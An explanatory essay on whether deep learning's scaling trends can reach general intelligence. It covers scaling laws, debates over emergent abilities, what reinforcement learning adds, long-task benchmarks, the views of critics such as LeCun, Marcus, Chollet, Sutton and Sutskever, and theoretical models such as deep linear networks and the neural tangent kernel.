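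*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) calls E the irreducible error. Some of this error comes from the text itself, because a passage can often continue in several equally reasonable ways. Similarly, even a perfect predictor of fair coin tosses would have a loss of 0.69 per toss. But E is a constant fitted to one family of models and one kind of text, so it doesn't directly measure how unpredictable language is. The formula may not be the best description of the data either, since *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) recommends more flexible curves.

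### From loss to abilities

Scaling laws predict the average loss over all tokens, which may barely change when a model gets much better at a rare skill. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a calculation. If a model learns to calculate and its probability for those answers rises from 10% to 90%, the loss on those tokens falls from 2.30 to 0.11, but this lowers the overall average by only 0.002.

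Attempts to predict test scores from the loss have had mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that scores closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Some scores fall as models grow. The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data. Researchers can therefore use the loss to rank such models, but they still have to test a model at each level of loss to find out what it can do.

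### Are the jumps real?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Emergence* (2025) compares this to a phase transition, such as water freezing. If large models gain abilities that small ones show no sign of, nobody can predict those abilities by studying small models.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps can come from the way researchers score the answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that continuous metrics show "smooth, continuous, predictable changes". For example, suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right:

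| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up.

This doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on a similar Chinese test. The scores stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level and then rose, even when the researchers measured the probability of the correct choice instead of counting right answers.

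In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) suggest that sudden jumps in ability can come from random variation between training runs, an explanation both sides had overlooked. They trained hundreds of small transformers of each size on addition, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, they fell into two groups, those that had learned to handle the longer numbers and those that had not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump when a run happened to land in the better group. The two groups remained distinct when the researchers used a continuous measure of loss.

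They also made 80 copies of a language model with half a billion parameters and gave each copy new random weights in its last attention layer and its output layer. They then trained all of each copy further and tested it on MMLU. With one mixture of training data, some copies scored near zero, while the others scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. Much of this split reflects whether a copy had learned to answer in the right format, so it is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

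*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found similar randomness within single training runs. Abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned the attention patterns needed for the task. This resembles the long plateaus and sudden drops in the parity experiments.

When researchers compare many different models, the jumps mostly disappear. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks across more than 5,000 entries on a public leaderboard. The dispute is now partly resolved, because a particular model can acquire a skill suddenly even though the chance of acquiring it grows smoothly with scale. Estimating that chance takes many training runs, which nobody can afford for the largest models.

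### What reinforcement learning adds

The scaling law describes pretraining, but developers then train models further with reinforcement learning, often rewarding answers that pass a mechanical check. A model rewarded only for correct answers learns nothing from a problem it never solves, so it is doubtful whether this training can take a model beyond what pretraining made possible.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that the methods they tested could not. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Here is an invented case with two problems:

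| Model | p for problem A | p for problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as good on the first try, but it has lost problem B altogether.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models solved more with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models also already gave a high probability to the trained models' solutions. In contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

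The researchers read the base model's answers to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in a school mathematics set and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) also argue that most of a model's ability is already there before this training. The pass@1 of their billion-parameter model rose from 58.0% to 61.3% during training, and its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. The high initial pass@256 supports their view, but the increase indicates that training did not narrow the range of problems this model could solve.

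*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) identifies more exactly where reinforcement learning changes a model's output. It let a base model write, but used the trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Making the base model favour its own most probable answers didn't consistently achieve the same gain on difficult competition problems, so the training did more than amplify existing preferences.

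**New combinations.** In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model operations on strings, then used reinforcement learning on combinations of two. The model learned to apply combinations it had never seen, including combinations of more than two operations. Next-token training on the same data didn't have this effect, and neither did reinforcement learning on single operations. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to combine given numbers into a target, such as 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. The models went on to solve larger problems that needed expressions of unfamiliar shapes.

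In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) help to reconcile the two sides with a controlled study. They pretrained small models only on invented arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems of that length. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 on those and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42%. The skill also transferred to problems with a new story setting if that setting made up at least 1% of the pretraining data, but not if it made up 0.1%.

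Yue and colleagues mostly tested familiar kinds of problems, on which base models already do well given enough attempts. That may be why they found no extension.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Language models give nearly every text some probability, so a base model could in principle produce almost any solution. If it gets each step of a 30-step problem right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a billion attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will solve the problem about 4% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but in practice nobody would have seen it produce the whole solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities in roughly this way.

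Yue and colleagues had suggested that training on long interactions might get past the limit they found, and Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, report that it does. Their trained agents stayed ahead of the base models as the number of attempts grew. In identical situations, the trained agent chose the better next action less than half the time, but it was better at recovering from mistakes. After a deliberate mistake in a programming task, it went on to succeed 38.5% of the time, against 22.9% for the base model. Most of the advantage disappeared when only a few turns were allowed.

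The choice of reward also matters. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model was trained to produce a particular string that it initially produced about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only exact matches failed, but giving partial credit for similar strings raised the success rate to nearly 50%, much as the lower steps of a staircase function help gradient descent.

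Trained systems still have clear limits. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and then tested them on problems that needed an unfamiliar strategy. Accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. Reinforcement learning seems to extend a model's abilities from what it can already do occasionally, so pretraining determines where it can start.

### Long tasks and hard mathematics

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this time horizon at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. A later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours" and warned that its current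 tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

A success rate of 50% is too low for most jobs. In METR's original 2025 study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, and extrapolating Claude's curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of well under a minute.

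AI has improved even faster at mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult problems with answers that a computer can check. The best score on its hardest level, Tier 4, was about 5% in July 2025. Epoch AI, which runs the test, released a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Errors in the old version may have lowered the early scores, but not by nearly enough to explain the rise.

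Agents have done less well at open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models exist. Still, open-ended research also requires judging which experiments would be convincing, unlike a FrontierMath problem, which comes with a definite question and answer.

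None of these tests involves physical work. Robots can't practise as quickly or cheaply as programs that solve mathematics problems, and text contains little of the detailed feedback needed to control a hand's grip. Success on computer tasks is therefore weak evidence about robotics.

### Networks and the systems around them

Most of these scores measure a network combined with other software, such as an agent's loop, notes and tools. A pass@256 score also relies on a person or program outside the network to recognise a correct answer among 256 attempts.

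Changing either the network or the software around it, while keeping the other the same, helps to show how much each contributes. Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, came from running the same network with different software. If a general-purpose loop and a file for notes are enough for one network to succeed but not for another, the first network's success is due mostly to its weights.

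Each success at a task proves that some parameter setting can do it with the software used, and that training can find such a setting. The same weights might still fail in a single pass or without tools. A failure proves less, because it tests only settings that training has found so far.

### Can the trends be extended to general intelligence?

The case for extrapolating is that the trends have lasted so long. Loss has followed a simple curve across a very wide range of model sizes, and the time horizons METR measures have grown exponentially since 2019. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws with the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which made good predictions before anyone could explain them. People who expected scaling to stop at a particular obstacle, such as research-level mathematics problems, have often been proved wrong within a year or two.

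The date when a trend reaches a given level depends heavily on its growth rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings from 16 hours. Starting from a 16-hour time horizon in March 2026, the trend would reach a working year in late 2027 at the faster rate and in late 2029 at the slower one.

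Further progress also takes increasing amounts of computation. By the corrected scaling law, halving the part of the loss above E takes about 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the data, which is 49 times the computation. Halving it again multiplies the computation by another 49. A model like DeepSeek's largest, which was trained on 33 trillion tokens, would need about 220 trillion for the first halving. Better methods and reinforcement learning can reduce the need for scale, but the formula can't predict their effects.

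More seriously, no trend measures general intelligence itself. The loss measures prediction, and METR's tasks have clear goals and scoring. Neither measures how much experience a system needs to learn something new, or whether it remembers what it learned in its next session. The trends are a reasonable guide if those abilities improve along with the measured ones. Otherwise, time horizons could keep doubling while systems still fail at work that depends on those abilities.

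## Components that critics say are missing

Several researchers think scale alone won't close these gaps because current systems lack a component, but they disagree about which one. Yann LeCun wants models of the physical world, Gary Marcus wants explicit symbols, and François Chollet wants a search through programs. Richard Sutton wants systems that keep learning after deployment, and Ilya Sutskever wants systems that generalise from as little experience as people do.

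### Is text enough?

In a February 2026 speech in India, LeCun said that public internet text amounts to about 10¹⁴ bytes, according to Hindustan Times. He compared this to what a child sees in its first four years (about 16,000 waking hours at two megabytes a second, or 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes). The child knows that a cup pushed off a table will fall, without having read anything. LeCun concludes that training on text alone can't produce human-level intelligence, and he points out that no robot can yet do what a cat can. In July 2026 he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video and industrial sensor data, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026).

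But by his own figures, a model trained on the whole public web has taken in as many bytes as the four-year-old. His argument therefore depends on what the bytes contain. The number of bytes is a poor measure of that, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical. Children born blind become generally intelligent without visual information, although they can touch, hear and move. The argument is stronger for robotics, but it applies only to models trained on text alone, and many current models also learn from images and sound.

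In a debate with LeCun, Google DeepMind physicist Adam Brown argued that predicting the next token can produce complex abilities at sufficient scale, just as evolution did by selecting for offspring, The Decoder reports. He cited Mathematical Olympiad problems that models had solved without seeing them in training. However, these problems don't test physical skill.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

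LeCun also thinks video won't help much if a network has to predict every pixel. A language model can give a probability to each token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, a network trained to minimise squared error on pixels will predict the average of the two outcomes, with a half-bright ball in each position.

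He wants networks to learn a world model instead. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defines this as a system that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. His design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives the loss for one version, which in simplified notation is

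L = average of ‖P(E(o), g(a)) − E(o′)‖² + λR(E)

Here o is the current observation, a is the action and o′ is the observation that follows. The encoder E turns each observation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and g does the same for the action. P predicts the next embedding. The encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. But it could also make every prediction perfect by giving all observations the same embedding, so the term R, weighted by λ, penalises that.

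To plan, the system encodes its goal, predicts the results of different sequences of actions, and picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

The results so far are modest. According to *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), Meta's V-JEPA 2 could plan how to handle objects without practising the particular task, after further training on a small amount of robot data. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that it took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a system that generated pixels. That is still far too slow for tasks that need quick reactions. *UniJEPA* (2026) lists planning success rates of 69% to 76% for four world models of this kind, including its own, which scored highest. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the performance of earlier systems "promising yet still limited".

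David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero proved that, under certain conditions, a version called LeJEPA recovers the true variables behind what it observes, such as an object's position and speed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) explains that the variables must follow a normal distribution and the data must cover the possible states evenly. In a test with a simulated robot arm, the network recovered the joint angles almost perfectly (R² of about 0.95) when the data covered them evenly. When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, R² never exceeded 0.5. This seriously limits the result, because most recordings of people and robots show them pursuing goals.

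Pixel prediction doesn't have to produce blurry frames, either. Current video generators sample one possible future at random instead of averaging them all, so their frames can be sharp. They may still use much of their capacity on irrelevant detail, which is the stronger part of LeCun's objection.

### Do errors compound?

LeCun has also argued since about 2023 that language models are doomed because they write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

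P = (1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 0.01, this is 37% at 100 tokens and 0.004% at 1,000. His slide specified "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model can't recover from them.

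**Constant errors.** *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that a few key tokens carry most of the risk. This alone doesn't make long answers more reliable. An average error rate of 1% over 1,000 tokens means ten expected errors. If they all fall on 20 key tokens, each of those is wrong half the time, and the chance of a perfect answer is about one in a million, which is lower than if the errors were spread evenly. Concentrating the errors helps only if errors on other tokens are very rare and the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text.

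**Independent errors.** Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models did the first step almost perfectly, but after 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had given every total correctly in fewer than half of the trials. The researchers then inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes it contained, the more often the models got later steps wrong, which shows that errors aren't independent and that, in this task, the dependence lowers accuracy. Larger models had the same problem.

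Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this weakness. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, while DeepSeek-V3 without a chain of thought failed at four steps. The formula also implies that a small improvement in the reliability of each step lets a model complete many more steps. The chance of success falls to 50% after about 69 steps when each step is 99% reliable, and after about 693 when each is 99.9% reliable.

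**Permanent errors.** *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) argues that a model can't undo an early mistake because it can't delete tokens. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a forum discussion, points out that a model can still reach a wrong answer midway and then correct it in later text, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. For example, if a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, and a 20% chance of recovering at each step once it is off course, it will be on course about 95% of the time, however long the text gets. Miranda proposes testing whether a model with recovery fits real systems better than LeCun's formula, but has not yet reported results.

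### What long tasks reveal about recovery

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found a pattern similar to LeCun's formula in METR's data on long tasks. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks succeeds at a quarter of two-hour ones. Ord's hypothesis predicts that the task length for 80% success is 0.32 times the length for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured a ratio of 0.25, which is within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

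In February 2026 Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, in which the hazard falls as the task proceeds if a parameter k is below 1. The fitted k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose agents succeed at 90% of easy one-hour tasks and 10% of hard ones, and each kind has a constant hazard. With equal numbers of both, the average success rate is 50% for one-hour tasks and (81% + 1%)/2 = 41% for two-hour tasks, well above the 25% that a single constant hazard would give. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success curves like METR's can't show that the hazard falls within a task, however accurate they are.

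Repeated runs contain more information. If the hazard within each task is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are as risky as one run of a two-hour task, so both runs succeed 41% of the time in the example. If the hazard fell during a task, one long run would be safer than two short ones. Zhao found no model in METR's data for which the evidence clearly favoured a falling hazard. For five leading models in an older data release, the evidence favoured a rising hazard, but in the newer release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. These conclusions also require assumptions that can't be verified from the data, such as that repeated runs are independent. The data therefore don't establish how well agents recover.

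Errors can also accumulate in LeCun's world models, because to predict ten steps ahead, the predictor takes its own previous prediction as input nine times. A robot can limit this by observing its surroundings again and replanning after each action. A language-model agent can do the same by running its program and reading the error messages. Whether a system predicts tokens or embeddings, how far its errors accumulate depends on how often it gets feedback and how well it uses that feedback.

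### Variables and symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks need machinery for handling symbols. In a 2018 essay for Nautilus, he illustrated this with the equation x = y + 2. Someone who understands it can bind the variable y to any number, including one they have never seen in an equation, and add 2. He argued that networks need large samples to approximate such universal rules.

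One of his experiments from the 1990s shows how this can happen. He trained a network to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which all end in 0, and it then failed to copy odd numbers. Training changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. Because the last digit was always 0, the weights attached to it never changed, and the network learned to end every answer with 0.

Transformers avoid this failure more easily because they use the same weights at every position. Attention can also copy whatever symbol is in a given position, which resembles reading a variable. Marcus allowed that some networks could implement operations on variables. He objected only to the claim that networks with no equivalent of these operations are enough. The remaining disagreement is whether engineers have to build the symbolic machinery or training can produce it.

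Many models now write programs and run them. In July 2025 Marcus argued that systems such as o3 and Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic software, because they did better when they could use a Python interpreter. He is right that the combined system is a hybrid. The interpreter binds variables and applies operations exactly, so the network no longer has to.

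But the network learned to write the program through gradient training, including which variables the program needs and what to do with them. This counts against the stronger claim that networks can't learn to handle abstract rules without built-in symbols. People also use computers for exact calculation, and nobody concludes from this that their brains lack a component. A better test would take away the interpreter. Reasoning models can multiply fairly long numbers by writing out the steps, so they can carry out at least some symbolic procedures without an interpreter, though less reliably.

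Marcus's position is hard to refute if any network that handles variables counts as implementing symbols. It is testable only when he specifies what training can't produce.

### Searching for programs

Chollet's *Deep Learning with Python* describes two kinds of abstraction. The first relies on similarity, as when a person recognises a new beetle because it looks like others. The second relies on identical structure, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code do the same job and replaces them with one function. Chollet thinks gradient-trained networks are good at the first but almost incapable of the second.

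Chollet proposes program synthesis to supply the component he considers missing. It searches through combinations of basic operations until it finds a program that fits the examples. Two or three examples can be enough, and a correct sorting program works on lists of any length. The difficulty is the number of candidates. With 50 possible operations at each step, there are about 10¹⁷ programs of ten steps. If a network could narrow each step to three plausible choices, only 59,049 would remain. Chollet wants networks to guide the search, and he wants systems to store useful pieces of program in a shared library so they don't have to solve the same problem twice.

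AlphaGo, which he cites as an early hybrid, supports the general idea. Its networks identified promising moves, and a conventional search explored their consequences. But its designers built the search for games with fixed rules, and an open-ended search for programs is much harder.

Reasoning models complicate his case. The textbook counts writing a chain of thought as a form of search and credits o3 with the first signs of genuine fluid intelligence. The success of reasoning models fits his view of single passes, but it also suggests that a gradient-trained network can learn to do much of the searching itself in ordinary text, without a separate program-search engine. Researchers could test whether such an engine adds anything by comparing the same network with and without it, using the same amount of computation, on tasks in an unfamiliar format.

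### Learning after deployment

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to the separation between training and use. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that it gets no feedback in ordinary use on whether it was right. Animals learn from the consequences of their actions throughout their lives. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which he wrote with David Silver the same year, predicts that this kind of experience will become the main source of data for AI.

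Reinforcement learning on programs and mathematics already lets models learn from the results of their outputs. But this training usually stops before deployment, and continuing it is difficult because new learning can damage old abilities. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989, after a network that had learned to add 1 to other numbers lost that ability while learning to add 2.

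A model with two weights can also forget an old task when it learns a new one. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. On task A, the input (1, 0) should give 1, and the model starts with the weights (1, 0), which solve it. On task B, the input (1, 1) should give 0. Training on B alone lowers both weights equally until they reach (0.5, −0.5), which solves B but gives 0.5 on A. The weights (1, −1) would solve both tasks, but the loss no longer includes A. Mixing in old examples prevents this, but it requires storing them and training on them again.

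Networks can also lose the ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of image. Accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early in the series to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the level of a linear model. Some units had stopped responding to any input, and others had very large weights that changed too slowly. Resetting a few little-used units to random weights throughout training preserved the ability to learn.

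Recent work on language models has reduced forgetting but not eliminated it. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on questions it could answer before. Its score fell by 89% when they retrained all the weights, but by 11% when they changed only the few memory entries most relevant to the new facts. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on examples, because it changes the model's existing behaviour less. In 2026 they also reduced forgetting by having a model respond after reading a demonstration, then training it to respond the same way without the demonstration.

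NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a world model that adjusts while it plans, for example when an object is lighter than expected. This is learning after deployment, but on a much smaller scale than learning a profession.

Developers can also leave the weights frozen and let the system keep notes. Notes may be enough for facts and instructions, such as a customer's preferences. They seem less suitable for skills that people can't easily write down, and Sutton's argument is strongest for those skills.

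### Learning from less data

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2024) calculates that a person playing continuously, at two hours a game, would need 44,750 years to play AlphaGo Zero's 196 million training games.

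Evolution might explain why people learn to see or walk so quickly. Sutskever's best argument is that it can't explain how quickly they learn mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. If people also learn these from fewer examples than deep learning models need, they probably have a better way of learning.

For language, the gap between a child's roughly 100 million words and DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens looks overwhelming. But the comparison leaves out several things:

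- The words take up about 0.6 gigabytes, while LeCun's estimate for four years of vision is more than 100,000 times that. In bytes, the child and the language model receive similar amounts. LeCun's argument that text contains too little therefore conflicts with the argument that children need hardly any data, unless most of what they see is irrelevant to learning language.
- A child can point at something, ask what it is and get an answer. A model in pretraining can't choose its next example.
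- The model learns dozens of languages, along with law and medicine. No child learns all this from 100 million words, so the training sets don't buy the same result.
- The teenager has had 16 years of experience before the first driving lesson. The fair comparison is with a pretrained model learning a new task, not with a network that starts from random weights.

Experiments with less data suggest that the gap in data efficiency between networks and children depends on the skill. The BabyLM challenge limits entrants to 100 million words of training data. In 2023 its winners did better on the competition's language tests than some models trained on trillions of words. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera worn by one child. It picked the right picture for a word 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Networks can therefore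 learn a good deal of grammar and some word meanings from child-sized data, but neither experiment produced a system with a child's general understanding.

### What each proposal would change

Most of these critics would keep gradient-trained networks. LeCun's world models use them, and Sutton's group modifies gradient training instead of replacing it. Marcus wrote in 2018 that he wanted to combine deep learning with symbols, not replace it. Chollet goes further by proposing a search through discrete programs, which has no gradients to follow, but he would still train networks to guide the search. Sublime, however, rejects neural networks as a basis for general intelligence. His evidence comes from systems several years old, such as AlphaStar, which could not adapt to StarCraft II maps outside its training set.

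Each position predicts that some simpler system will fail, so success by that system would refute it:

| Critic | What would change | Finding that would refute the position |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Objective and data | A model that predicts tokens or pixels controls robots in unfamiliar homes as well as people could |
| Marcus | Architecture | A network without built-in symbols or an interpreter reliably applies new rules to unfamiliar symbols |
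| Chollet | Architecture and search | A network without a separate program search learns tasks in unfamiliar formats from as few examples as people need |
| Sutton | Data and memory | A model with frozen weights and a notebook improves as much as a person over months in a new job |
| Sutskever | Learning method, not yet specified | Existing training methods let a pretrained model learn new skills with as little practice as an adult |

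## How much of deep learning's success is explained

A good theory of deep learning could settle some of these disputes before anyone ran an experiment. Existing theory can do that only for simplified networks and a few features of real ones.

### Describing, predicting and deriving

Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law describes the losses of the 400 models they trained and, if the trend continues, predicts the loss of a larger model before anyone trains it. But it doesn't explain why loss falls at the rate it does, because its exponents come from fitting curves to those results. To derive the exponents, a theorist would have to start from the text, the architecture and the training rule.

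*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) similarly distinguishes predictions that extend an observed pattern from predictions derived mathematically. Nguyen thinks predictions in deep learning research apply more narrowly than those in physics. The gravity that acts on objects on Earth also keeps the Moon in orbit, whereas most regularities in deep learning hold only in closely related settings.

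Simon and colleagues point out that researchers know a network's exact equations and can record every weight and gradient during training. But researchers can't solve the equations, because so many weights affect one another and because nobody has a simple description of real data.

### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network has several layers but no ReLU or other nonlinear operation. It can compute only weighted sums of its inputs, so it can't do the nine-parameter network's task. But its output depends on products of weights from different layers, so its training resembles that of ordinary networks in some ways. Theorists can also solve the equations that describe this training exactly.

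The smallest example has two weights, u and v, and outputs uvx. Suppose the correct output is sx and the loss is ½(s − uv)². If the training steps are very small, the weights change at the rates

du/dt = v(s − uv) and dv/dt = u(s − uv)

These equations keep u² − v² constant, so weights that start equal stay equal. Their product a = uv then follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

which has the solution

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

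where a₀ is the starting value.

In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that larger two-layer linear networks can be described by many independent copies of this equation, one for each pattern that links inputs to outputs, where s is the strength of the pattern. This requires uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights that line up with the patterns. In data about living things, the difference between plants and animals might be a strong pattern and the difference between two finches a weak one.

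With a₀ = 0.001, the network learns these percentages of a strong pattern (s = 3) and a weak one (s = 1):

| Time | Two layers, strong pattern | Two layers, weak pattern | One layer, either pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

At a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 steps. A one-layer network follows da/dt = s − a and learns both patterns at the same pace, so the order in which the two-layer network learns them comes from its depth. The two-layer network learns a pattern at a rate proportional to how much of it the network has already learned, so learning starts slowly. Smaller starting weights increase the time between learning the two patterns. With a₀ at one millionth, the network has learned half of the strong pattern at time 2.5 and half of the weak one at 6.9.

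This order may help generalisation if noise mostly produces weak patterns, because training can stop before the network learns them. Simon and colleagues note that ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions first. The equation doesn't apply to those networks, so it can suggest what researchers might look for in them but can't predict how they will behave.

### Very wide networks

Another solvable case is a network so wide that training barely changes its hidden units. Suppose the output is (a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ)/√n, where each hidden value hᵢ is about 1 in size and each output weight aᵢ is +1 or −1. Training can raise the output by 1 by moving each hidden value by 1/√n, up if its output weight is +1 and down if it is −1. That is 0.1 for 100 units but only 0.001 for a million. Since the weights hardly move, the slope of the output with respect to each weight hardly changes, so the output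 is almost a linear function of the weights.

The neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another:

K(x, x′) = Σ (slope of the output at x) × (slope of the output at x′)

The sum runs over all the parameters. For the nine-parameter network at the start of its training step, K is 12 when both inputs are (1, 1). With squared error, the step changes the output by −2 × learning rate × error × K, or −0.02 × 12 = −0.24, so the output falls from 1 to 0.76, as in the direct calculation. Between (1, 1) and (1, 0), K is 5, so the predicted output for (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0.90. It actually fell to 0.86, because the step also switched on a hidden unit that had been off for that input.

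In the limit of infinite width, K stays constant during training, so theorists can calculate the trained network's predictions without training it and estimate its error on new data for any target. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) describes a 2019 test of this on image networks by Jaehoon Lee and colleagues. Early in training, the networks behaved much like their linear approximations. The match should improve with width and fade as the hidden units change.

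### What the kernel picture gets wrong

Researchers call training "lazy" when the hidden values barely change. The alternative is feature learning, in which the hidden units adapt to the data. Dividing the output by n instead of √n causes feature learning in the example above, because every hidden value then has to move by 1 to raise the output by 1, however wide the network is.

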